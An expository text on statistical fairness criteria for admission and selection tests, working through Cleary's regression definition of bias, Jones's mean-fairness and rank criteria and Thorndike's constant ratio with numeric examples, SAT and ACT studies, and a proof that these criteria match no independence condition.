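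With two groups and a common line, therefore, the average error is zero for both groups or for neither, although Cleary's definition seems to allow a separate verdict on each. With three or more groups, a line that overpredicts one group must underpredict at least one other, but its average error may be zero for the rest. Cleary recognised this connection between the groups' errors, and observed that when the intercepts of the groups' lines differ, there will be consistent errors within each group.

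The size of a group's error also depends on how many people are in the other group. In the example, suppose that both groups have the same mix of scores, and that at every score group a's students earn 0.20 less on average than group b's. Because group b makes up nine tenths of the pool, the common line lies 0.18 above group a's own line and only 0.02 below group b's. If group a's 100 students kept the same scores and grades but group b shrank from 900 students to 100, with the same average grade at each score, the common line would move to the midpoint and overpredict group a by only 0.10. If group b left the college, group a's error would be zero.

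When the groups have different average scores, the common line hides part of the gap between them. Let g be the gap in outcomes between two parallel group lines, p the share of the pool that belongs to group a, and ρ the correlation between group membership and score. The size of the average error for group a is then

(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) g.

If the groups have the same average score, ρ is zero and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, as in the example. If their averages differ, the slope of the common line can change to account for some of the difference between the groups as though it were an effect of the score. This is why, when every student in group b at the original college earned half a grade point more, the refitted line overpredicted group a by only 0.16. The groups were equal in size, so with equal average scores the overprediction would have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But 80% of group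 a and only 20% of group b had scored 60, which makes ρ equal to 0.6 and the overprediction 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.16.

A group's average error from a common line can therefore be much smaller than its advantage or disadvantage at a given score. The average error reflects most of that gap for a small group and little of it for a large one. The more the groups' scores differ, the less of the gap it reflects for any group.

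### Common, majority-group and fixed lines

Whether Cleary's criterion is non-comparative depends on where the predictions come from. For the earlier example of a college with 100 students in group a and 900 in group b, the table shows the errors measured from three different lines. For the third, suppose that the college chose a line before the students arrived, and that it turns out to lie 0.05 below group b's line.

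| Reference line | Average error, group a | Average error, group b | What outside group a can change its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common line | −0.18 | +0.02 | Group b's size, scores or grades |
| Group b's line | −0.20 | 0 | Group b's grades at given scores |
| Line fixed in advance | −0.15 | +0.05 | Nothing |

With the common line, Cleary's criterion fails the fixed-group test, which checks whether a change in one group can alter the verdict on another. Shrinking or removing group b is enough to change group a's prediction error, and removing it makes a biased test unbiased.

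Anyone who applies Cleary's definition after group b has changed must fit a new common line, because the line that turns test scores into predicted grades is part of the definition. One could object that the fixed-group test holds a group's predictions fixed, and that the error for group a changes here only because the college has fitted a new line. This objection works if the criterion applies to predictions that the college has already made. But Cleary was defining bias in a test, which produces scores rather than predicted grades, and, as Hutchinson and Mitchell stress, treated bias as a property of the test itself rather than of its use. Their label "non-comparative" therefore suits the first half of the definition, about errors of prediction for a subgroup, better than the second half, about the common regression line.

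Cleary's statistical procedure is even further from a test of one group alone, because it tests whether two groups have the same regression line. The result describes both groups together, so it can't differ between them. The researcher checks which group's outcomes the common line overpredicts only after finding a difference.

Many researchers measure a minority group's errors from the majority's line. Hutchinson and Mitchell do the same when they illustrate Cleary's criterion with a diagram of two groups, calling the test biased for one group because the other group's line underpredicts it. The advantage is that the minority's error no longer depends on the relative sizes of the groups, and the line does not tilt to absorb part of the gap. This method also shows what happens when a college applies a formula it developed for its existing students to newcomers. But the verdict on the minority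 still depends on the majority's grades. If instructors graded group b more generously, raising its grades by 0.10 at every score, group a's overprediction would grow from 0.20 to 0.30 with no change in group a. The majority's average error is zero by construction, so this version of the criterion could never find a test biased against the majority on average.

A line fixed in advance passes the fixed-group test. The college might take it from an earlier year's students or from the test's publisher. The line can have been fitted to data from several groups, as long as nobody refits it afterwards. The errors need not cancel, so the line can overpredict for both groups, underpredict for both, or be right about one and wrong about the other. Each group therefore gets its own verdict, as the first half of Cleary's definition seems to imply.

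The disadvantage is that the result then depends on the line at least as much as on the test. Suppose professors at the college mark more leniently and every grade rises by 0.3. The old line now underpredicts everyone's grades, so the test counts as biased against both groups under the criterion, although it may rank students exactly as well as before. Adding 0.3 to every prediction would remove the general shift without changing any of the test questions.

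Giving each group its own line would not help either. A least-squares line fitted to group a alone has an average error of zero for group a, whatever the test, so every test would pass a check of average error. If the line comes partly or wholly from other groups' current data, the criterion is comparative. The result is both informative and independent of other groups only if the line comes from outside the current data, and the researcher is then evaluating the test together with that line.

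### What later studies of admission tests found

Research since Cleary has used several of these lines, and the choice affects how to read the results. George Temp's *Validity of the SAT for Blacks and Whites in Thirteen Integrated Institutions* (1971) used the majority's. The study had two predictors, so it compared regression planes instead of lines. At many of the 13 institutions, a single plane did not fit both Black and white students. But when Temp applied equations suited to white students, the predictions for Black students as a group were about equal to their actual grades or higher. Temp found that the institutions differed too much to support one conclusion about all of them, and urged admissions officers to study their own.

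The College Board, which owns the SAT, has used common lines on a far larger scale. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, analysed the first-year grades of 223,858 students at 171 four-year institutions. They fitted a common line within each institution, calculated every student's error, and averaged the errors by group. Because each institution had its own line, differences in how strictly colleges grade did not distort the predictions. But the average error at each institution was then zero by definition, so they could not use the method to compare, say, public colleges with private ones.

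| Group | Number of students | Error using SAT | Error using high school grades | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 97,080 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Women | 126,778 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Black | 16,004 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 47,175 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 25,209 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| White | 122,750 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The figures for men and women show the cancellation in real data. The men's average overprediction of 0.16 totals about 15,500 grade points. Dividing that total by the number of women gives 0.12, the underprediction in the table, so one could have calculated the women's error without looking at their grades. Language shows a related effect. Students whose best language is English made up 82% of the sample and had an average error of almost exactly zero, which Marini and colleagues observe one should expect from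 the group's size alone.

Women have the clearest complaint here, given Cleary's remark about predictions that are too low. The SAT overpredicts the college grades of Black and Hispanic students, as it did at Cleary's third college. High school grades overpredict them by more than the SAT does, and the overprediction for Black students is smallest when colleges use the two together. A college that dropped the SAT and relied on high school grades alone would therefore make its predictions for Black students more biased in Cleary's sense.

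Marini and colleagues consider the errors minor. When they used SAT scores and high school grades together and divided each group's error by a standard deviation, only one group, 319 Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander students, reached 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. But they average the errors over all scores, so a group with crossing errors like those in the invented table would appear to have no error. They also measure errors from common lines, which understates how far apart the groups are. Relative to the common lines, women did 0.28 grade points better than men.

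Researchers do not agree on why the lines differ. Marini and colleagues list several possible reasons, including differences in earlier schooling, in students' experiences at college and in how strictly courses are graded, but doubt that anyone can isolate the sources precisely. Measurement error can also produce overprediction, even when ability leads to the same grades in every group. Suppose that each point of ability raises grades by 0.025, that two groups differ by 10 points in average ability, and that within each group 80% of the variation in scores reflects ability and 20% reflects luck. Among people with the same score, those from the lower-scoring group are more likely to have been lucky. Their ability is lower on average by 20% of 10 points, or 2 points, so their grades will be 0.05 lower on average. Aguinis and colleagues also argue that statistical artefacts, including measurement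 error, could explain the common finding of overprediction for minorities.

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compared more and less advantaged students with equal SAT or ACT scores. The students entered several highly selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023, except in 2020. Instead of measuring errors from a pooled line, the paper estimated the relation between scores and first-year grades separately for each group, under four definitions of disadvantage. This is close to Cleary's own comparison of lines, and it would reveal errors that a group average hides.

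They found similar lines. Students from less advantaged high schools and students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups both did slightly worse than others with the same scores, but only the difference for underrepresented groups was statistically significant. Friedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tests show "no calibration bias", because the scores do not underpredict the performance of disadvantaged students. Cleary's definition also counts consistent overprediction as bias. By that standard, the result for underrepresented groups is a small bias in their favour, as at the college in the southwest six decades earlier.

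Here too, grades exist only for admitted students, and an applicant admitted with a low score usually had some other strength. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that it does not affect their comparison if those strengths are related to test scores in the same way in each group. That is a substantial assumption, because colleges could consider race in admissions for most of the period.

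Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a study from the organisation behind the ACT, uses no reference line. The sample was 4,711 students at ten public institutions in one southern state, and the outcome was whether a student's first-year average reached a C. Sanchez fitted models to 3,298 of the students and kept the other 1,413 for evaluation. The evaluation students played no part in fitting the models, so the predictions for them were fixed in advance, and each group's average error could have been used to judge the predictions for that group without comparing it with another. But all five fairness measures in the study are ratios between two groups, such as the accuracy of the predictions for Black students divided by their accuracy for white students, and Sanchez treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable.

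## Jones's criteria: average predictions and shares of the top ranks

The looser interpretation of Cleary's definition requires only that a group's predictions be right on average. Marshall B. Jones made this a separate criterion in his 1973 article "Moderated Regression and Equal Opportunity", and added two criteria about who reaches the top of a ranking. The article is hard to obtain, so the definitions below follow the appendix to Hutchinson and Mitchell's survey.

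- A test is **mean-fair** to group a if the group's average predicted outcome equals its average actual outcome: E(Ŷ | A = a) = E(Y | A = a).
- A test is **fair to group a at position n** if the group has the same share of the top n candidates by score as of the top n by outcome.
- A test meets the **general standard** for group a if it is fair to the group at every position n.

Hutchinson and Mitchell say that Jones, like several other researchers of the period, defined criteria to explore the concept of fairness, not necessarily to recommend them. They treat mean-fairness and the general standard as properties of a test, but fairness at position n as a property of how the test is used, presumably because the college chooses the number of places.

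### Group intercepts and moderated regression

A college can always achieve mean-fairness on past data by giving each group its own intercept. Suppose that the college predicts grades with

Ŷᵢ = c_g + dRᵢ,

where c_g is the intercept for the group that person i belongs to and d is a slope that all groups share. The derivation for the common line carries over, except that only members of group a have c_a in their predictions. Setting the derivative with respect to c_a to zero therefore gives

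−2 Σ (Yᵢ − c_a − dRᵢ) = 0, summed over the members of group a.

The prediction errors sum to zero within group a as well as across the whole pool, so the predictions are mean-fair to group a. The same holds for every other group with its own intercept.

In the earlier example, the college had 100 students in group a and 900 in group b, with the same mix of scores in both groups. The common line overpredicted group a by 0.18 and underpredicted group b by 0.02. Separate intercepts would lower every prediction for group a by 0.18 and raise every prediction for group b by 0.02, making the test mean-fair to both groups.

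The derivation does not depend on the slope. If the scores were unrelated to grades within each group, the fitted slope would be zero and the college would predict the group's average grade for every member. Those predictions would be mean-fair, although the test would be useless. For the groups whose regression lines crossed at a score of 50, separate intercepts would also leave the errors of 0.15 at each score, because both intercepts would be 1.25, the same as for the common line.

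The result also applies only to the data used for fitting. If grades typically vary by 0.6 around the line and a group has 25 students, chance alone will usually put the group's intercept off by about 0.12 (0.6 divided by the square root of 25). Predictions for next year's students would then be wrong on average by about that much, even if the group and the college had not changed.

"Moderated regression", the term in Jones's title, refers to a regression in which group membership can change the relation between score and outcome. The variable that changes the relation is the moderator. Kang (2024), in *Models of Moderation in Regression*, traces the general equation to a 1956 paper by Saunders. With one test and two groups, it is the equation for separate lines that researchers use to apply Cleary's definition:

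Ŷ = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + b₃AR.

The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the groups' intercepts, and b₃ is the difference between their slopes; strictly speaking, only b₃ represents moderation. Kang classifies the model with separate intercepts and a shared slope as analysis of covariance, the method Cleary used. Mean-fairness therefore does not require a full moderated regression, although the full equation also produces it.

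Researchers were already treating race as a moderator when Jones wrote. O'Leary, Farr and Bartlett (1970), in *Ethnic Group Membership as a Moderator of Job Performance*, examined selection tests separately for white and Black people in seven studies, whose subjects included toll collectors, correctional officers and keypunch operators. Using Cleary's definition, they found many cases in which a single prediction rule for everybody would have been biased, though not always against the minority. Moderator analysis remained common. Aguinis, Petersen and Pierce (1999), in *Appraisal of the Homogeneity of Error Variance Assumption*, counted 87 articles in three leading journals that had used it with a categorical moderator since 1987.

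One of the eleven possible patterns in the model O'Leary and colleagues were testing shows how little mean-fairness can require. In this pattern, high scorers do better than low scorers in one group and worse in the other. If the two slopes are equal and opposite, and the groups have the same size and the same mix of scores, the shared slope is zero. The college would again predict the group average for everyone and be mean-fair to both groups, although the scores contain information about each group.

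Separate intercepts also mean that two people with the same score receive different predictions if they belong to different groups. Adjusting results by group has been controversial in American employment testing. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that in 1981 the US Employment Service began to report each person's percentile rank within their own ethnic group, a practice sometimes called "race-norming". Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

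### The top 80 of 200 candidates

For the criterion of fairness at position n, suppose the college has 80 places for 200 applicants, 100 from each group. It would select the 80 with the highest scores, but suppose again that all 200 enrol, so that everyone's grades are known. The 80 students with the best grades count as successful.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Selected and successful (true positives) | 40 | 5 |
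| Selected but not successful (false positives) | 20 | 15 |
| Successful but not selected (false negatives) | 20 | 15 |
| Neither selected nor successful (true negatives) | 20 | 65 |

Group a has 40 + 20 = 60 of the top 80 by score and 40 + 20 = 60 of the top 80 by outcome. Group b has 5 + 15 = 20 in each top 80. The test is therefore fair to both groups at position 80.

The number of people selected from a group is its true positives plus its false positives, and the number successful is its true positives plus its false negatives. Since both totals include the true positives, they are equal exactly when the group has as many false positives as false negatives.

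Under the criterion, wrongly selected students can offset wrongly rejected ones, so it permits large differences between groups in the true positive rate and precision. The college selects 60% of group a and 20% of group b. The true positive rate, the share of successful students who are selected, is 67% in group a (40 of 60) and 25% in group b (5 of 20). Precision, the share of selected students who succeed, is also 67% in group a and 25% in group b. The two rates are equal within each group because equal numbers of false positives and false negatives give them the same denominator.

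Fairness at position n is also a form of mean-fairness. Let the predicted outcome be 1 for anyone the college selects and 0 for anyone else, and let the actual outcome be 1 for anyone who is successful and 0 for anyone else. Group a's average prediction and average outcome are then both 0.60. The general standard requires the group's two averages to be equal whatever cutoff the college uses.

Treatment equality is a comparative relative of this criterion in machine learning. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) define it in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* as the requirement that the ratio of false negatives to false positives be the same in every group. A system with twice as many false negatives as false positives in each group satisfies treatment equality but not Jones's criterion, which requires equal numbers of each. When the college selects as many people as it counts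 as successful, however, the two kinds of error must be equally common in the whole pool, so the only ratio that all groups can share is 1. In that case treatment equality holds if and only if the test is fair to every group at position n.

### Thorndike's constant ratio

Two years before Jones, Robert Thorndike proposed a similar but explicitly comparative criterion, called the constant ratio criterion. It requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the groups' selection rates should also have a ratio of 50 to 80. Thorndike did not require the groups to share a regression line, and he allowed a college to set a different passing score for each group.

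Jones's criterion at position n sets this ratio at 1 for the group in question. To see when Thorndike's criterion does so too, write S for the number selected from a group, T for the number who would succeed and k for the common ratio. Then S = kT in every group, and adding the groups together gives

total selected = k × total successful.

If the two totals are equal, k must be 1. Thorndike's criterion is then the same as fairness at position n for every group, as in the example with 80 places.

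Usually, though, there are fewer places than people who could succeed. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, compared several selection rules in a case with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. Both groups have the same regression line, but minority applicants score lower on average. About 31% of them could succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. That makes 231 people who could succeed, so Thorndike's common ratio must be 100/231, or 0.43.

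Jones's criterion at position 100 uses a stricter definition of success, because it compares the people selected with the 100 best performers. Cole assumes that outcomes in each group follow a normal distribution and that the minority average is half a standard deviation lower. Under these assumptions, about 10 of the 100 best performers would come from the minority.

| Selection rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
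|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted outcomes | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Fair at position 100 (Jones) | 10.4% | 22.4% |
| Constant ratio (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |

If selectors choose the applicants with the highest predicted outcomes, the minority's share of places is less than half its share of the best performers, even though the common line is equally accurate for both groups. This happens because an imperfect test predicts outcomes close to the average for most people. Few members of the lower-scoring group have predictions high enough to be selected, but many do better than their predictions.

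Cole's most extreme case is the best argument for criteria based on shares. In this case, the minority's regression line is flatter than the majority's and lies below it in the relevant range. If the college chose the applicants with the highest predicted outcomes, it would select no minority applicants, even though 15.9% of them could succeed. Accurate predictions for the group would not help those applicants. Thorndike's criterion guarantees such a group some places, however badly the test predicts its members' performance.

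A weakness of Thorndike's criterion is that someone has to decide what level of performance counts as success. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, any disparity in selection can satisfy the criterion if this level is chosen suitably. In Cole's case, for example, the first row of the table would pass if success meant performing about 2.8 standard deviations above the majority average. So few people reach that level that the minority's success rate would be only 19% of the majority's, matching the ratio of 4.5 to 23.9. With Jones's criterion, n determines both how many people the college selects and how many count as successful, so the college cannot adjust the level of success separately. The general standard also removes the choice of n.

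Thorndike's and Jones's criteria also differ in how they treat rejected applicants. Thorndike's rule keeps the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed constant across groups, but the ratio of people rejected to people who would fail can still differ. Under his rule in the table, this second ratio is 1.25 for the minority and 1.57 for the majority. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick showed in 1976 that both ratios can be constant across groups only if the groups have equal success rates or each group's selection rate equals its success rate. Jones's criterion at position n directly requires a group's selection rate to equal its success rate, so it treats selection and rejection alike.

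Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine learning counterpart to Thorndike's criterion and could find no common name for its ratio, the number of positive predictions divided by the number of actual positives. Miconi (2017) had already proposed this ratio in *The impossibility of "fairness"* as a measure of how harshly a system treats each group. Miconi required it to be equal across groups, as Thorndike's criterion does, and "ideally, equal to one", the value that Jones's criterion requires. Miconi also proved that if the groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect system that equalises this ratio must violate both separation and sufficiency, unless its predictions are all the same. Thorndike's criterion therefore does have a counterpart in machine learning, but it is not one of the independence conditions.

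### Shuffled scores and the general standard

The general standard sets strict requirements for the composition of the ranking, but it does not require the test to identify the right people within a group. An example involves six applicants, three from each group, numbered within their groups from best outcome to worst.

| Position | Ranked by outcome | Ranked by score | Members of group a so far, in either ranking |
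|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | a₃ | 1 |
| 2 | a₂ | a₂ | 2 |
| 3 | b₁ | b₃ | 2 |
| 4 | a₃ | a₁ | 3 |
| 5 | b₂ | b₁ | 3 |
| 6 | b₃ | b₂ | 3 |

The last column is the same for both rankings at every position, so the test meets the general standard for both groups. But the best student in group a has that group's lowest score, and the worst student of all six is ranked third. If the college had three places, it would admit b₃ and reject b₁.

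The same trick works for any number of people. If we take a test that ranks everybody perfectly and shuffle the scores at random within each group, every position in the ranking still belongs to someone from the same group as before, so the general standard still holds. But apart from chance patterns, the scores now contain no information about which members of either group will do well. An admissions office that knew how outcomes were distributed in each group could get the same result with a lottery instead of a test.

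The example with 80 places is close to such a lottery. If the college chose 60 members of group a and 20 members of group b at random, it could expect to select 36 of the 60 successful students in group a and 4 of the 20 in group b. The test selected 40 and 5, only five more of the 80 successful students than chance would. Yet it gets the same verdict at position 80 as a perfect test.

Thorndike's criterion, the constant ratio, is likewise insensitive to how strongly scores and outcomes are correlated, as Lewis (1979) observed in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study of selection for air traffic control training in the United States. Lewis warned that an agency could satisfy the criterion while selecting majority and minority applicants with very different chances of success, and the group with the lower chance would then lose more of its trainees during the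 course. The same insensitivity protects a group whose performance the test predicts badly, because the criterion guarantees the group places regardless of the test's accuracy, but it also means that the criterion cannot be used to detect an inaccurate test.

Whether mean-fairness is "weaker" than the general standard, as Hutchinson and Mitchell call it, depends on how the college makes its predictions. For example, the original college, with grades of 2.0 and 3.0, could revise its test so that 65 members of group a and 35 members of group b score 60. Three quarters of all students who score 60 and one quarter of those who score 40 would still earn a 3.0, so the common line would stay the same.

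| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Students who earned a 3.0 | 65 | 35 |
| Students who scored 60, original test | 80 | 20 |
| Students who scored 60, revised test | 65 | 35 |
| Average grade | 2.65 | 2.35 |
| Average predicted grade, original test | 2.65 | 2.35 |
| Average predicted grade, revised test | 2.575 | 2.425 |

Exactly 100 students score 60 and exactly 100 earn a 3.0, so position 100 is the only position where ties do not make the rankings ambiguous. The original test is mean-fair to both groups but unfair at position 100, where group a holds 80 of the top 100 places by score but only 65 by outcome. The revised test is fair at position 100 but underpredicts group a's average outcome by 0.075 and overpredicts group b's by the same amount.

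The conflict is general. Suppose that a test meets the general standard and there are no ties. Replace each person's score with the outcome that holds the same rank, so that the highest scorer gets the highest outcome in the pool, and so on down. Group a's new scores are then exactly its own outcomes, in a different order, and have the same average. A college that used these new scores as its predictions would be mean-fair, and in that case mean-fairness really is the weaker criterion. But a regression line fitted to them pulls predictions towards the pool's average. Its slope is ρ, the correlation between the new scores and the outcomes, and group a's average error is

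(1 − ρ) × (group a's average outcome − the pool's average outcome).

The revised test has ρ = 0.5, and group a's average is 0.15 above the pool's, which gives the error of 0.075. The error is zero only if the test predicts perfectly or the group has the same average outcome as the pool. In 1971, Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible except in the same two cases. A separate intercept for each group would make the revised test's predictions mean-fair too, but students from different groups with the same score would then have different predicted grades.

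### Whether Jones's criteria judge one group alone

Mean-fairness passes the fixed-group test if the predictions are held fixed, but the two rank criteria do not clearly pass even then. In the example with 80 places, suppose that ten members of group b who had missed the top 80 by outcome earn much better grades and push out ten members of group a. Group a still has 60 of the top 80 by score, but now only 50 by outcome. The test is no longer fair to group a at position 80, although every score and grade in group a is unchanged. A group's share of a pooled ranking depends on everyone in the pool, even though the criterion's wording concerns only group a's share and so fits Hutchinson and Mitchell's label "non-comparative".

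With two groups, either both pass the criterion or both fail it, at each position and under the general standard. This is because group b holds whatever places group a does not. If group a has 60 of the top 80 places in both rankings, group b has 20 in both. If group a has ten more places by score than by outcome, group b has ten fewer. With three or more groups, one group can pass while others fail, but no group can fail alone.

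Fairness at position n would become non-comparative if the college fixed a passing score and a satisfactory grade in advance, and required the number of people in group a who reach the passing score to equal the number who earn the satisfactory grade. Group a would still need as many false positives as false negatives, but group b's results could not affect either number, and the two groups' errors would no longer have to cancel out.

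Miconi's figures for the COMPAS risk scores show this independence. COMPAS labelled 2,174 of 3,695 Black defendants high risk, and 1,901 of the 3,695 reoffended, a ratio of 1.14. It labelled 854 of 2,454 white defendants high risk, and 966 of the 2,454 reoffended, a ratio of 0.88. COMPAS therefore predicted 273 too many reoffenders in the first group and 112 too few in the second. If the total number labelled high risk across both groups had to equal the total number who reoffended, the excess in one group would have to equal the shortfall in the other.

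## Why no independence condition can express these criteria

Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the non-comparative criteria match none of the independence conditions, but they do not prove it. The proof below, which is not in their survey, follows from the definitions and covers mean-fairness, Cleary's criterion and Jones's two criteria about shares of the top ranks.

A statement is equivalent to a criterion if, for any data, it is true when the criterion holds and false when the criterion fails. The statement could be a single independence condition, such as A ⊥ R, or a combination, such as "demographic parity holds, and either separation holds or sufficiency fails". Whether a combination is true depends only on which of its conditions are true. Two colleges are therefore enough to rule out every such statement, provided that each independence condition has the same truth value at both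 colleges and the criterion holds at only one.

The mismatch arises because Cleary's and Jones's criteria depend on the numbers that the scores and grades stand for, and the independence conditions do not. Suppose a researcher had the college's table of counts, with the two scores labelled "blue" and "green" and the two grades labelled "circle" and "square". The researcher could still check all three independence conditions, but could not calculate an average prediction error or tell who was at the top of the ranking. The older criteria do not need a further kind of evidence, such as facts about causes. Like the independence conditions, they are "observational" as *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) defines the term, meaning that the joint distribution of the variables is enough to decide whether they hold.

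### A college with only one group

Suppose the college admits only group a. As before, 20 of the 100 students score 40 and earn 2.25 on average, and 80 score 60 and earn 2.75 on average. The college borrows another college's prediction line, which gives 2.75 for a score of 40 and 3.25 for a score of 60. The average prediction is 3.15 and the average grade is 2.65, so the predictions are not mean-fair to group a. They also fail Cleary's criterion, because they exceed the average grade by 0.5 at each score.

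All three independence conditions still hold. Everyone at this college belongs to group a, so learning a student's group never changes the distribution of scores or grades.

If the college replaces the borrowed line with its original one, Ŷ = 1.25 + 0.025 R, the predictions become mean-fair and meet Cleary's criterion. The three independence conditions hold just as they did before, so no combination of them can be equivalent to either criterion.

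In practice, a women's college might underpredict its students' grades on average if it used a formula fitted to men and women together. No independence condition would fail there with sex as the protected attribute.

The one-group argument does not cover Jones's rank criteria, which always hold at a one-group college because the group has all the top places in both rankings. A defender of the independence conditions could also reply that the conditions were meant only for populations with at least two groups. Renaming the scores and grades gives an argument that works for any number of groups and also covers the rank criteria.

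### Renaming scores and grades

Independence depends on how often values occur together, not on their size or order. If the college reports a score of 40 as "blue" and a score of 60 as "green", the green students are the students who scored 60. Three quarters of them still earn a 3.0 in each group, so sufficiency still holds, and demographic parity and separation still fail.

To prove this in general, let f be a one-to-one renaming, so no two scores receive the same new name. A standard axiom of conditional independence in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) is that if X ⊥ Y | Z and W is a function of Y, then X ⊥ W | Z. Demographic parity, A ⊥ R, therefore implies A ⊥ f(R). Because f is one-to-one, R is also a function of f(R), so A ⊥ f(R) implies A ⊥ R, and the two statements are equivalent.

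The same steps work for the score in separation and for the outcome in sufficiency. That leaves the variable after the bar, such as the score in sufficiency. The people with R = r are exactly the people with the new score f(r), so the college would compare the same people as before.

The renaming has to be one-to-one. If the college reported both 40 and 60 as "pass", every student would have the same score and demographic parity would hold, although it had failed before.

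Loosening the independence conditions would not help, because an approximate condition is just as unaffected by renaming as an exact one. Barocas and colleagues observe that demographic parity is the same as zero mutual information between group and score. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and a looser condition could allow a small amount of it. But *Estimating Mutual Information* notes that it stays the same under smooth one-to-one changes to either variable, and *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) gives the same result for mutual information conditional on a third variable.

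Mean-fairness does depend on the numerical values of the predictions. At the original college with two groups, the common line is mean-fair to both. If the college adds 10 to every prediction, it forecasts grades of 12.25 and 12.75 and overpredicts both groups by 10 on average, so the predictions are no longer mean-fair to either group. But this only relabels the predictions, so every independence statement about group, score, prediction and outcome is as true or false as before.

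This also applies to conditions that concern only one outcome, such as equality of opportunity, which compares selection rates among people who would succeed. If the college also raises its cut-off for predicted grades by 10, it admits the same people.

Mean-fairness requires predictions and outcomes to be on the same scale, so that we can subtract one from the other, and no independence condition requires this. Some changes of scale do preserve mean-fairness. If the college multiplied both the grades and the predictions by 25, averages that were equal would stay equal.

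Changing the order of the scores can change whether a test meets Jones's rank criteria. The revised version of the college's test was fair to both groups at position 100, with 65 members of group a in the top 100 by score and 65 in the top 100 by outcome. Suppose the college reverses the scale, giving a 40 to everyone who had a 60 and a 60 to everyone who had a 40. The top 100 by score now has 35 members of group a and 65 of group b, while the top 100 by outcome stays the same. The test is no longer fair at position 100, although every independence statement keeps its truth value.

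Reversing the scores can also make a test fail the general standard. In the example with six applicants, the groups appeared in the order a, a, b, a, b, b in both rankings. Reversing the scores changes the order in the score ranking to b, b, a, b, a, a, so the test fails at the first position. Reversal does not always cause a failure. If four applicants with different outcomes rank in the order a, b, b, a, the order of the groups is the same in both directions. But one failure is enough to show that the standard is not equivalent to any combination of independence statements.

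Cleary's criterion needs a different example if the predictions come from a common regression line. If the college added 10 to every grade and refitted the line, the line would be 10 points higher and the errors would be unchanged. Refitting can also compensate for multiplying every grade by a constant, so the renaming has to stretch the scale unevenly.

Suppose groups a and b have the same number of students, and half of each group scores 40 and half scores 60. At both scores, everyone in group a earns a grade of 2, while members of group b earn a 1 or a 3 with equal chance. The average grade is 2 at both scores in both groups, so the common regression line is flat at 2, and the test meets Cleary's criterion for both groups at both scores.

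The college then gives more weight to outstanding work by recording each 3 as a 9, which raises group b's average grade to 5. Cleary's criterion now fails whether the college keeps its old predictions or fits a new common line. With the old predictions, the college underpredicts group b by 3 at both scores. The new line is flat at 3.5, so it overpredicts group a by 1.5 and underpredicts group b by 1.5.

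| | Grades 1, 2 and 3 | Grades 1, 2 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Holds | Holds |
| Separation | Holds | Holds |
| Sufficiency | Fails | Fails |
| Cleary's criterion | Holds | Fails |

Demographic parity and separation hold in both columns because the scores are unrelated to both group and grade. Sufficiency fails in both columns because, at a given score, only group b's grades vary.

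This change keeps the grades in the same order, so it would not affect Jones's rank criteria. Mean-fairness and Cleary's criterion depend on the size of the values and the rank criteria depend only on their order, but independence depends on neither. So no logical combination of independence statements about group, score, prediction and outcome is equivalent to any of these criteria, whether a college applies the criterion to one group or to all.

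Machine learning researchers already use this fact. Barocas and colleagues, for example, take a test that satisfies sufficiency and rename its scores so that the test becomes calibrated within groups. This works because renaming the scores does not affect sufficiency.

### Counterexamples in both directions

No independence condition guarantees mean-fairness, and mean-fairness in every group does not guarantee any independence condition. This is a stronger claim than that the criteria are not equivalent, because one criterion can imply another without being equivalent to it, as being square implies being rectangular.

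Let the outcome be 1 if a student succeeds and 0 otherwise, so that a prediction is a chance of success. Suppose the college predicts 0.5 for everyone, and 60 of the 100 students in each group succeed. Demographic parity and separation hold because all predictions are the same. Sufficiency holds because students with a prediction of 0.5 succeed equally often in both groups. But the college underpredicts both groups by 0.1 on average, so it is not mean-fair to either group.

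This can also happen when predictions differ between students. In each group, the college could predict 0.3 for half the students, of whom 40% succeed, and 0.7 for the other half, of whom 80% succeed. Both groups would have the same mix of predictions and outcomes, so all three conditions would hold. The average prediction would still be 0.5 and the success rate 60%.

In the opposite direction, the college can be mean-fair to both groups while all three independence conditions fail:

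| Group | Predicted chance of success | Students who succeeded | Students who did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| a | 0.3 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| b | 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Group a's average prediction is 0.6, and 60 of its 100 students succeed. Group b's average prediction is 0.3, and 30 of its 100 students succeed. Demographic parity fails because half of group a's students have a prediction of 0.9, but none of group b's do. Separation fails because 35 of the 60 successful students in group a have that prediction, but none of the successful students in group b do. Sufficiency fails because students with a prediction of 0.3 succeed 50% of the time in group a and 30% of the time in group b.

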